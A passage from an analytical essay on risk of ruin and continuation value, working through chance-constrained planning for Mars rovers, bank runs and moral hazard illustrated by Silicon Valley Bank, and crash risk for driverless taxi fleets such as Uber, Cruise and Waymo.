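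The result supports premise 3 for this task, since the settings that broke cables also had more variable costs. It is weaker evidence for risk aversion. The damage penalty was 10, which may be reasonable in a laboratory where someone can replace a cable. Suppose stiff arms have a cost of 25 per fall before damage and break a cable in 10% of falls, while softer arms have a cost of 27 and break one in 1%. With a penalty of 10, the stiff arms have the lower average cost, 26 against 27.1. If the penalty is above about 22, the softer arms have the lower average cost. A broken arm on the moon could prevent much of the remaining mission, so a risk-neutral program with a realistic penalty might choose the softer arms too.

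The learning process itself broke cables. A robot bound for the moon should therefore do this kind of learning on Earth.

### Dividing a failure limit among decisions

Space agencies often express caution as a limit on the probability of failure. Before Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by comparing its chance of landing safely with a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014, *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*).

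Chance constraints like these are awkward for planners because dynamic programming works by adding up costs step by step, and the chance of failing at least once isn't a sum of the chances at each step. Ono and colleagues get around this as follows:

1. Set a limit Δ on the chance of failure over the whole mission.
2. Add up the chances of failure at every step. The sum is never less than the chance of failing at least once, so a plan that keeps the sum below Δ also meets the mission's limit.
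3. Add a penalty λ for each failure to the mission's other costs, and find the cheapest plan by working backwards from the end.
4. Raise λ if the plan is too risky, lower it if the plan is more cautious than necessary, and repeat. This usually takes 10 to 30 rounds.

Geibel and Wysotzki's method for error states adjusts a weight in much the same way.

Suppose the chance of losing a rover over 100 drives must be no more than 1%. Dividing that limit equally allows a 0.01% chance of loss on each drive. If the drives are independent, the total chance of loss is 1 − 0.9999^100, or 0.995%, so adding the risks together overstates the total only slightly. If a team misread the limit and allowed a 1% chance on every drive, the total would be 63%.

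Dividing the allowed risk equally among drives is rarely best. Suppose 90 of the drives cross firm ground at a risk of 0.002% each, and the other ten lead to valuable sites at a risk of 0.05% each. A limit of 0.01% per drive would rule out all ten valuable sites, even though the total risk of all the drives is only 0.18% + 0.5% = 0.68%, well within the mission's limit. Engineers use the term *risk allocation* for dividing the allowed risk among drives to gain the most science.

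*Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) uses a similar objective for a solar-powered rover on the moon. Its planner is designed to have the rover visit as many scientific sites as possible while keeping the chance of mission failure below a limit.

The allowance also has to change during the mission. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) treats failure as ruin and updates the remaining allowance after every action. Suppose a mission with a 1% limit is equally likely to find easy or hard ground. The plan can allow a 0.2% risk on easy ground and 1.8% on hard ground, since the average is 1%. If the rover then finds hard ground, its remaining allowance is 1.8%. A planner that still enforced 1% would rule out science that the original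 plan permitted.

But a team can't reset its risk allowance after every success and still claim to meet the original limit. Renewing a 1% limit every 100 drives allows a 9.6% chance of losing the rover over 1,000 drives.

Brázdil and colleagues also let their planner choose at random, because this can earn more reward under the same risk limit. Suppose a safe site yields 3 samples and a site with a 2% risk of losing the rover yields 10 on average. Tossing a coin between them yields 6.5 samples on average and meets a 1% limit. However, a team that lost its only rover this way would find it hard to defend the coin toss.

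### A simulated landing on Mars

Ono and colleagues tested their method on a simulated landing at East Margaritifer, a site on Mars. They used orbital images to map obstacles and steep slopes in a square 2 km across, and placed nine scientific targets in it. The spacecraft could correct its landing point three times, by up to 3 km, then 20 m, then 6 m, with a random error each time. They set the planner to minimise how far the rover would have to drive after landing to visit a set number of targets.

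| Failure limit | Calculated risk | Expected drive | Penalty for failure (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 911 m |

With a 1% limit, the best plan aimed near a target with obstacles around it. With the tighter limits, it aimed near another target that required slightly more driving but had fewer obstacles nearby. Cutting the risk by a factor of about 100 added less than 8 m, or 1.2%, to the expected drive.

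The last column gives the penalty for failure that each limit implies. At the 1% limit, the planner behaves like a risk-neutral planner that counts a failed landing as equivalent to 725 m of driving. No space agency would give up a rover to save 725 m of driving, or even 911 m. If extra driving is the only drawback of caution here, even the 0.01% limit may be too loose. Stakeholders often find it easier to agree on a limit than on a penalty, but they should check what penalty their limit implies.

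The method is slightly more cautious than it needs to be. On one simulated map, Ono and colleagues ran each plan 10,000 times. Plans that limited the chance of failure to 10%, 1% and 0.1% failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of runs. The simulations used the planner's model of random disturbances, so they tested the calculation but not whether the model was right.

### What caution costs

Caution also added little distance when Ono and colleagues planned routes around randomly placed obstacles. Across 100 maps, lowering the allowed chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% lengthened the average planned route from 82.6 to 87.2 units, about 6%.

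Avoiding risk sacrifices more science when the danger and the science are in the same place. In *Reducing Risk and Increasing Exploration Payoff with Symbiotic Rover Pairs*, Amato writes that missions avoid the destinations with the greatest scientific payoff, such as caves, canyons and pits, because they are too dangerous for a primary rover. Amato proposes sending cheaper companion rovers into them, so that the main mission continues if a companion is lost.

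Caution also takes time. Operators of Mars rovers examine the ground carefully and plan each path because terrain is the greatest single source of risk, according to an article in the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. The article argues that a rover like Curiosity has to be "very risk-averse in order not to lose the asset".

Suppose a rover can drive 100 m per sol with a 0.02% chance of getting stuck each sol, or 50 m with a 0.005% chance. Over 1,000 sols, it has an 82% chance of surviving at the fast pace and a 95% chance at the slow one. But it covers about 91 km on average at the fast pace and only 49 km at the slow one. A team that wanted at least a 90% chance of survival could use the fast pace on about 370 sols and cover around 65 km. Whether the extra safety is worth giving up 26 km depends on what else the team would lose with the rover.

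A rover that avoids dangerous ground also learns less about it. *Active Traversability Learning via Risk-Aware Information Gathering for Planetary Exploration Rovers* notes that conservative driving produces too few measurements of hazardous conditions to predict well where a rover will slip. Learning programs that rarely visit a dangerous state have the same problem.

A scout can collect some of that information at lower risk. *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026) describes a field test in which researchers used a scout's measurements to map the strength of the ground, then drove a rover by remote control along two routes. The rover slowed down and stopped on the direct route, in an area the map marked as risky, but got through on a route planned to avoid such areas. One drive on each route can't establish how reliable the maps are, but the test illustrates how better information can reduce what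 a mission gives up to be cautious.

*An Approach to Science and Risk-Aware Planetary Rover Exploration* (Candela and Wettergreen, 2022) describes a program that estimates how much a rover would learn from each place and how much its wheels would slip on the way there. The program gives more weight to places where the mineral content is still uncertain, and plans paths that increase the scientific return while limiting the risk.

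The researchers tested the program in simulations based on real Mars data, with paths at different levels of risk. According to Universe Today, Candela said that even when the simulated rover took large risks, it did not run out of worthwhile places to visit and still made interesting finds. This suggests that a mission in difficult terrain can still be productive with a well-chosen route. How much risk is acceptable still depends on the value of the rover's remaining mission. *Balancing risk and reward in planetary exploration* (2022) suggests that scientists could use the method to compare routes in advance, which would leave that judgement to them.

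### More driving with less supervision

Caution slows Perseverance less than it slowed earlier rovers because Perseverance makes more of its own driving decisions. Its navigation system, AutoNav, photographs the ground while the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and steers between *waypoints*, the intermediate destinations that planners on Earth select. Perseverance has used AutoNav for more than 90% of the distance it has driven, compared with about 5% for the earlier version on Spirit and Opportunity.

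On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest drive on another world, having covered 45.22 km in 2,006 sols. It averaged about 22.5 m per sol, compared with 8.8 m for Opportunity. Autonomy is one reason for the difference, and power is another. Perseverance has a nuclear power source, while the solar panels on Spirit and Opportunity generally provided enough energy for at most four hours of driving a day, according to Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone of JPL.

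Perseverance can also adjust its own schedule. A schedule written on Earth has to leave spare time and energy in case an activity takes longer than expected, and much of that margin is wasted when nothing goes wrong. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software that reduces this waste by making scheduling decisions on the rover. The software has raised scientific productivity by more than 10% since late 2023, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

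In December 2025, NASA also tried using AI to plan rover routes. People on Earth normally do this, usually placing waypoints no more than 100 m apart to avoid hazards. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives for which engineers gave the task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

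According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover. Nobody on Earth can therefore stop a rover that is about to sink. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of Perseverance and checked more than 500,000 variables. This is a practical answer to premise 5, since a simulation can reveal some of a new planner's mistakes before they endanger the real rover.

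Two successful drives provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if each drive had a 1% chance of trapping the rover, both would succeed 98% of the time. Dividing a 1% limit equally over 100 drives allows a risk of 0.01% per drive, and a team would need about 30,000 drives without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below that level. No Mars programme will have such a record soon, so the probabilities in a chance constraint have to come mostly from terrain models and simulations. A plan calculated to meet a 1% limit may be much riskier if those models are wrong.

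### Taking more risk late in a mission

A chance constraint gives a failure on the last sol the same weight as one on the first, although the early failure loses far more science. Expected return accounts for the difference. Suppose a rover collects one sample per sol and can make one trip into a canyon for four extra samples, with a 5% chance of being lost before it collects them. On average, the trip gains 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 samples and loses 5% of the samples still to come, so it is worth making only when fewer than 76 sols of ordinary work remain.

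With 100 sols left, the expected total is 98.8 samples if the robot goes to the canyon immediately, 100 if it never goes, and 103.8 if it goes at the end. A risk-neutral team should therefore save the canyon for last. Like the owner of the two-mode machine, the team takes more risk near the end because losing the robot then would forfeit fewer future samples.

Wear can have the same effect even when the mission has no fixed end date. If worn parts give the rover a 1.5% chance of failing on each sol, it will last only about 67 more sols on average, so the canyon is worth visiting now.

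A real change in attitude to risk may also be reasonable after the planned mission. If the sponsors mainly want the rover to achieve a set list of objectives, the team should protect the rover's chance of completing them. Once the rover has done so, further results are a bonus, and the team can accept more variation in those results in exchange for a higher average.

A robot's policy may need to change at that point too. In *Variable Risk Dynamic Mobile Manipulation* (Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto), the uBot-5 robot learned to lift a partly filled 1 kg bottle in 30 trials, which took less than two and a half minutes of robot time. The researchers then used the data from those trials to choose risk-averse policies for two new situations, a cramped workspace and a low battery. These policies worked better there without any more trials, and five further trials improved them again. A rover team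 could use the same approach to reduce risk aversion late in a mission, although the experiment only tested making the robot more cautious.

The planned end of a mission may be a poor guide to how much useful life a rover has left, so outliving the plan is not in itself a reason to take risks. Opportunity worked for 5,021 sols after its planned mission, 98% of its total life. If its team had gambled with it on sol 91 because it had already done its job, they would have risked nearly everything it went on to achieve. Few machines last that long, and nobody could have known that Opportunity would, but a rover in good condition still has substantial continuation value.

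Perseverance is in that position now. It has already driven more than twice the 20 km maximum in its original plan. All its driving systems still work, NASA has extended the mission to about the end of 2028, and its project manager expects it to keep driving for "many years to come". There may be less reason for caution than when it landed, but losing the rover now would still mean giving up a great deal of future exploration.

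## Banks: capital, failure and the incentive to gamble

When a bank fails, its owners lose only what they invested, and depositors or a government insurer bear the rest of the loss, whereas a space agency that loses a rover bears most of the loss itself. A bank's owners may therefore want more risk as ruin gets closer, which is the opposite of the recommendation in premise 4.

### Insolvency and runs

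A bank's *equity*, also called its capital, is the value of its assets minus its debts. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash, 84 in loans and 100 in deposits. Its assets total 104, so its equity is 4. If the loans lose more than 4 in value, the bank is *insolvent*, because it can't repay its depositors in full. Equity is like the reserve in the ruin formula, where doubling the reserve squares the probability of ruin.

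A bank can also fail while its assets still exceed its debts. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) explain this with a simple model in *Bank Failures*. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank runs out of cash after paying 20 and a receiver takes over. Suppose the loans are worth 10% less to the receiver, who doesn't know the borrowers as well as the bank did. The receiver then has 75.6 to share among the remaining depositors, who are owed 80. Anyone who expects other depositors to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first, and that fear can cause a solvent bank to fail.

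This bank fails whatever its depositors do if its loans are worth less than 80. It can survive any run if they are worth at least 88.9, since a receiver could then still raise 80. Between those values, its survival depends on whether depositors run. With equity of 12 and deposits of 92, the two limits would fall to 72 and 80, so the bank would be safe from runs with loans worth 84. Other banks could also stop a run by lending 80 against the loans. Depositors who never withdraw, whom Correia and colleagues call "sleepy", could also prevent one if they held at least 80 of the deposits.

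In practice, runs rarely destroy healthy banks. Correia and colleagues reviewed about 160 years of American bank failures and found that nearly all the failed banks had weak finances, whether or not they suffered a run. Before deposit insurance, failed banks' assets covered only about 75% of their debts on average. For a solvent bank's recovery to be that low, receivership would have to destroy at least a quarter of its assets' value, so most of these banks were probably insolvent already.

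The best-known counterexample, the Bank of the United States, is doubtful too. The economist Milton Friedman said that a run in December 1930 brought down a "perfectly good bank". Later researchers found that the bank had lent heavily on property in a falling market, made loans to insiders and hidden its problems.

Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that strong banks also suffer runs. But they have usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising new equity or temporarily suspending withdrawals. The banks that failed in runs have therefore mostly been those whose reserves were already low.

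### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022, and it put much of the money into long-term government and government-backed bonds. Such bonds are very unlikely to default, but their prices fall when interest rates rise.

SVB classified most of its bonds as *held to maturity*. Accounting rules let a bank record such bonds at cost, so a fall in their market price doesn't reduce its reported equity. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, these bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022. A rise of one percentage point in market interest rates would therefore lower their value by about 6%.

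The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives most of the figures for what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Unrecorded losses on held-to-maturity bonds are $1.3 billion |
| End of 2022 | Those losses reach $15.2 billion, against equity of $15.5 billion |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB's parent announces the sale of $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion, and a plan to raise $2.25 billion from investors |
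| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits |
| 10 March 2023 | Customers ask for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closes the bank that morning |

Customers had tried to withdraw about 86% of the bank's $166 billion in deposits within two days. By comparison, Continental Illinois lost 30% of its deposits over ten days in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost about 10% over 16 days in 2008, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

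Few of the usual indicators were alarming. SVB's parent had a main capital ratio of 12%, against an average of 10% for similar banks. This ratio compares equity with *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which bonds unlikely to default count for little, however far their prices might fall. Until August 2022, examiners gave SVB's liquidity the best rating on a five-point scale. A week before the run, only one of the 24 analysts who covered the parent's shares recommended selling them.

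### When paper losses become real

Whether SVB was solvent before the run depends on how its bonds are valued. It had $15.5 billion of equity with the bonds at their recorded cost, but almost none at market prices. *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting* (2024) applies a model to SVB that counts these losses against capital. In the model, the bank is at first solvent but arguably illiquid, and in later quarters it could be both illiquid and insolvent if forced sales push prices down enough.

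SVB could have waited for the bonds to repay in full, but only if it could keep cheap deposits in the meantime. If its depositors had all stayed and accepted interest two percentage points below the market rate, the bank would have saved about $3.3 billion a year, enough to cover the $15.2 billion loss in under five years. If they left, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss and no longer had the savings that might have helped make it solvent.

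A bank has a problem similar to that of a trading desk that its managers may close after one bad day, but depositors can act without a rule or a warning. The loss that SVB's parent announced on 8 March was only about 12% of the bank's equity. The bank failed because customers took the loss as a sign of larger ones and so many of them could withdraw their money at once.

About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the $250,000 per-depositor limit for government insurance. In May, the FDIC (2026), which insures American deposits, published a staff study based on daily transaction records from SVB and two other banks that failed in spring 2023, Signature and First Republic. American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023* reports that the top 0.5% of depositors held 39% of SVB's deposits. The largest depositors were more likely to run even after the researchers accounted for insurance.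 Fully insured retail customers mostly stayed, and at SVB their balances rose.

A run isn't always an absorbing state. A presentation by Cipriani identifies 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023, many of which survived. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic to keep it going, but it failed a few weeks later.

### What owners gain from a coin flip

Premise 4 assumes that whoever makes the decisions also bears the losses from ruin. *Limited liability* violates this assumption because shareholders don't have to repay a failed bank's debts.

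The bank in the earlier example has assets of 104 and deposits of 100. A safe plan keeps its equity at 4. A risky plan leaves it with assets of either 114 or 90, with equal probability.

| | Safe plan | Heads | Tails | Average of coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 4 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Depositors and their insurer | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Total assets | 104 | 114 | 90 | 102 |

The coin flip lowers average assets by 2 but raises the owners' average equity by 3, because depositors or the insurer lose 5 on average. Risk-neutral owners who look only at their equity should take it. If they had to repay depositors from their own savings, they would average 2 from the coin flip and prefer the safe plan.

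Now suppose that a bank that survives has a *franchise value* F (also called *charter value*), which is the value today of its future profits beyond an ordinary return. This is the bank's continuation value, and its owners lose it if the bank fails. The safe plan is then worth 4 + F to them and the coin flip is worth 7 + F/2, so the safe plan is better for them only if F is more than 6.

In general, owners with equity K and franchise value F gain 10 on heads and lose K + F on tails, so they should refuse the coin flip only if K + F is above 10. A bank whose equity has fallen from 4 to 1 needs a franchise value above 9 to deter its owners, but the losses that reduced its equity have probably reduced its franchise value too. In Dutta and Radner's model, the owner grows more cautious as cash runs low because the firm has no creditors to share its losses.

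SVB's behaviour in 2022 looks a little like this kind of gamble. It had *hedges*, contracts that would gain value if interest rates rose, but it removed them while rates were rising because it predicted that rates would soon fall. The Federal Reserve OIG treats this as a serious error of judgement, and the evidence doesn't show that managers deliberately bet with depositors' money. But their incentives were poor. Examiners found that weaknesses in risk management wouldn't reduce an executive's bonus.

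### Whether depositors can restrain a bank

Depositors could protect themselves by charging for risk. If uninsured depositors knew about the coin flip in advance, they would demand 110 on heads to make up for receiving only 90 on tails. The owners would then keep 4 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of 2, and would choose the safe plan.

This restraint works only if depositors can see the risk and would lose money from it. Insured depositors have little reason to monitor it. *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018) uses daily records of individual accounts at a bank in trouble. Uninsured depositors left after bad news from the bank's regulator, but the bank raised the interest it paid on fixed-term deposits and largely replaced the withdrawn money with insured deposits. The same pattern appeared in a large sample of other banks that faced regulatory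 action.

Uninsured depositors can also punish a bank by withdrawing their money if it takes more risk than they expected. That threat can make a bank careful, but depositors can't use it to make small reductions in the bank's risk. Once SVB's customers were worried, most of them could protect themselves only by withdrawing, which increased the risk of failure for everyone else.

### Evidence on franchise value

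American deposit insurance charged banks the same rate whatever risks they took, yet it worked well for most of its first fifty years. Serious problems began only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested the explanation that limits on competition had made bank charters valuable, and that when competition increased, banks had less to lose and took more risk.

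In the example, if a bank expects to earn 0.5 a year above an ordinary return and its owners discount the future at 5% a year, its franchise value F is 0.5/0.05 = 10, and the owners refuse the coin flip. If competition halves the extra profit, F falls to 5 and the owners accept it. Doubling the discount rate to 10% would have the same effect.

The working-paper version, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, describes a test on 85 large American banking companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley treated a high ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their book value as a sign of market power. Companies with higher ratios had more capital relative to assets, measured at market value. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought them less likely to fail.

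The measure reflects more than franchise value. In the example, a bank with no franchise could raise the market value of its equity from 4 to 7 by choosing the coin flip, since investors would pay for the chance to pass losses to the insurer. That would make risky banks appear to have valuable franchises, so it can't explain why Keeley found the opposite. A more serious problem is that good management could make a bank both valuable and safe. Bad loans could also reduce both a bank's market value and its capital without any change in its owners' attitude to risk.

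Later researchers looked for the link in other periods and other types of lender. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, found that American bank holding companies with higher franchise value held more capital and spread their lending more widely. For savings and loans, which specialise in home mortgages, economists tested first whether competition lowers franchise value, and then whether lower franchise value, combined with deposit guarantees, leads to more risk. Results on the second question have been mixed, although many studies agree with Keeley.

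Even if franchise value makes banks careful, limiting competition to protect it makes customers pay for the banks' extra profits through higher loan rates and lower interest on savings.

### What capital rules add

Regulators can deter the coin flip more directly by requiring more equity. If the owners of the bank with assets of 104 have to fund 11 of that with equity, they refuse the coin flip even without any franchise value. If they have to fund 14, their equity covers the whole loss on tails, so they compare average assets of 104 without the flip and 102 with it.

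Capital requirements can partly defeat their own purpose if equity is expensive for a bank. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, argue that holding more equity reduces future profits and therefore franchise value. In the example, a rule that raised K by 3 but lowered F by 4 would make the coin flip more attractive. But equity, unlike franchise value, also absorbs losses if the bank gambles anyway.

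Regulators also have to decide how much equity each type of risk requires. For shares, bonds and other assets that banks trade, international rules long used value at risk (VaR). In 2016 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that sets these rules, decided to replace VaR with *expected shortfall*, another name for CVaR, and to change the cut-off from the worst 1% of cases to the worst 2.5%.

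The change hardly matters if losses follow a bell curve, since VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall is 2.34. It matters when large losses are rare, because VaR can leave them out, as it did for the robot crossing sand. A trading position with a 0.8% chance of losing 100 has a VaR of 0 but an expected shortfall of 32, so if capital requirements were based only on VaR, a trader could take the position and appear to run no risk.

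This reform wouldn't have fixed SVB's main problem. It applies to assets that banks hold for trading, and SVB's largest losses were on bonds that it said it would keep.

The United States hasn't yet put the new standard into effect. In March 2026, American regulators issued three capital proposals to replace an unpopular one from 2023 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The regulators set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). A trade body for derivatives dealers estimated that they had cut the impact of the trading rules by 59% for banks that use their own risk models (Bautzer, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*, 2026).

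Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to approve the final version of the rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

The Federal Reserve's *stress tests* estimate how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed voted 6–1 in September to average each bank's results over two years. One stated aim is to make capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Steadier requirements are easier for banks to plan around, but they respond more slowly to danger. If a bank's estimated loss rises from 2% to 4% of its risk-weighted assets, the average in the first year is only 3%.

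### Who bears the ruin

Owners with a valuable franchise can still be less careful than other people would like. Suppose the bank has equity of 4 and a franchise value of 8, so its owners refuse the coin flip. They then consider a plan with a 98% chance of raising assets to 105 and a 2% chance of reducing them to 80. After counting the franchise they might lose, the owners gain 0.74 on average, while the insurer loses 0.4.

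The two together are better off by 0.34. But a failed bank also harms borrowers who can't easily find another lender, and companies that can't pay their staff. If this harm exceeds 17 per failure, the plan is bad for society as a whole, but the owners would still choose it. These people can disagree without being risk-averse, because each can be maximising an expected value that leaves out someone else's losses.

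Shareholders who own parts of many banks can average their results across them. An executive whose career depends on one bank can't, and may prefer more caution than the shareholders do. But an executive who receives large bonuses for growth and keeps them after a failure may prefer more risk than the shareholders do.

The insurer covers many banks too, but it can rely on averages only if the banks fail independently. If each of 1,000 banks has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the insurer can expect about ten failures and almost never more than twenty. If the same shock threatens all the banks, the insurer might see no failures for decades and then hundreds at once. About 9,000 American banks failed in the Great Depression. In 2023, rising interest rates lowered the value of bonds held by many banks at the same time, and SVB's failure alone cost the insurance fund an estimated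 $16.1 billion.

The government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature on the Sunday after SVB closed, so customers with deposits above the insurance limit didn't lose their money. The guarantee limited the harm to other businesses, but it gave large depositors less reason to check on their banks in future. It also didn't calm all depositors immediately, as Cipriani's count includes runs on 19 banks on the Monday after the announcement.

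## Autonomous vehicles: one crash, one fleet

A driverless taxi company makes millions of trips in parallel, so its crash risk averages out, unlike a lone rover's. But its cars share the same software and depend on a few permits, so one crash or repeated mistake can stop the whole fleet.

### What a crash can end

The run is a life for a pedestrian or passenger who dies, and a few years of service for a wrecked car, which the company can replace. For the company, the run is the whole programme, including every trip it would otherwise have made.

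Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has made enough trips for its average crash rates to be meaningful. Waymo estimates that across 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes (82%) and 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (95%) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026, and about three serious ones instead of 58.

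Chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large. Deaths are harder to compare, because American roads have only about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly three over this distance. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT raises a different problem, which is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may be weak evidence of how safe today's cars are. If serious crashes happen once per 90 million miles, a new version that doubled the rate could drive tens of millions of miles before anyone noticed.

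The averages also don't protect the company from a single very bad crash. Suppose one ride in 100 million ends in a crash that closes the programme. A customer who takes 500 rides a year has a 1 in 200,000 chance per year of being in that crash. But a fleet that provides half a million rides a week, about Waymo's current number, has a 23% chance per year of closing. Doubling the fleet raises that to 41%. The programme lasts 100 million rides on average whatever the fleet's size, so a larger fleet tends to close sooner.

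Even a risk-neutral company has a strong reason to avoid such a crash. If the programme is worth $10 billion, a 1 in 100 million chance of losing it on each ride has an expected cost of $100 a ride, more than most fares. If society values preventing a death at $10 million, the same chance of one death has an expected cost of 10 cents a ride. A bank's owners can leave much of the cost of failure to other people, but the owners of a driverless fleet may lose far more from a fatal crash than they would ever pay in damages. The fleet's owners have less reason to worry about crashes that regulators and the public would overlook.

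### How the Uber and Cruise programmes ended

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

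The software recognised that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. Uber relied on the human operator to react during that second, but the operator was looking at a phone. The delay presumably made ordinary trips smoother by reducing unnecessary braking. In this case the steadier policy was more dangerous, the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

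Uber stopped testing in every city and left Arizona. It resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh nine months later, and in December 2020 it announced the sale of the division to Aurora, another self-driving company. Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running a much larger service when it had its own crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

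California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars. Some returned to the road in 2024 with safety drivers. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report about the crash. In December GM stopped funding the taxi service, having spent more than $10 billion.

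Both companies drove again after their crashes, so neither crash was strictly an absorbing state. The owners ended the programmes later, when they decided that the continuation value no longer justified the cost. The crashes had presumably lowered that value by delaying revenue and losing public trust, but other pressures contributed. Uber was also losing money during the pandemic, and GM cited growing competition and the expense of expanding. Cruise's lack of candour did damage that a more cautious driving policy couldn't have prevented.

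### Waymo's freeway suspensions

A regulator can restrict a whole fleet without a serious crash, as happened to Waymo in California. Sataua reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

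Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November the company filed two recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns hand signals from police and emergency workers at junctions, and Waymo had already updated the software.

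Stopping thousands of cars because of a few mistakes can be reasonable when the cars share the same software. If three of them ignore a lane closure, the rest of the fleet would probably do the same in the same place, whereas the same mistake by three human drivers would be little evidence about other drivers. An advantage of shared software is that one correction can reach every car, while human drivers mostly have to learn from their own mistakes.

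That advantage depends on the correction working. Similar incidents in May led to a nationwide pause in freeway rides. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July, and by November the cars were entering construction zones again.

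Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are asking why Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. These failures don't show that the new versions were worse than the old ones, so they aren't clear cases of performance oscillation. But a company that expects each version to fix the last one's faults may resume service too early.

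The freeway suspension also stopped only part of Waymo's service. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so its run continues, but with a smaller return.

### A shortcut with a 13.5% chance of a crash

A company that knows how likely a crash is can include a penalty for it in the reward. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) simulate a car that must cross a map of about 8,000 open squares. The car loses 1 point for each move and earns 300 for arriving. A crash ends the trip and gives a reward of −40.

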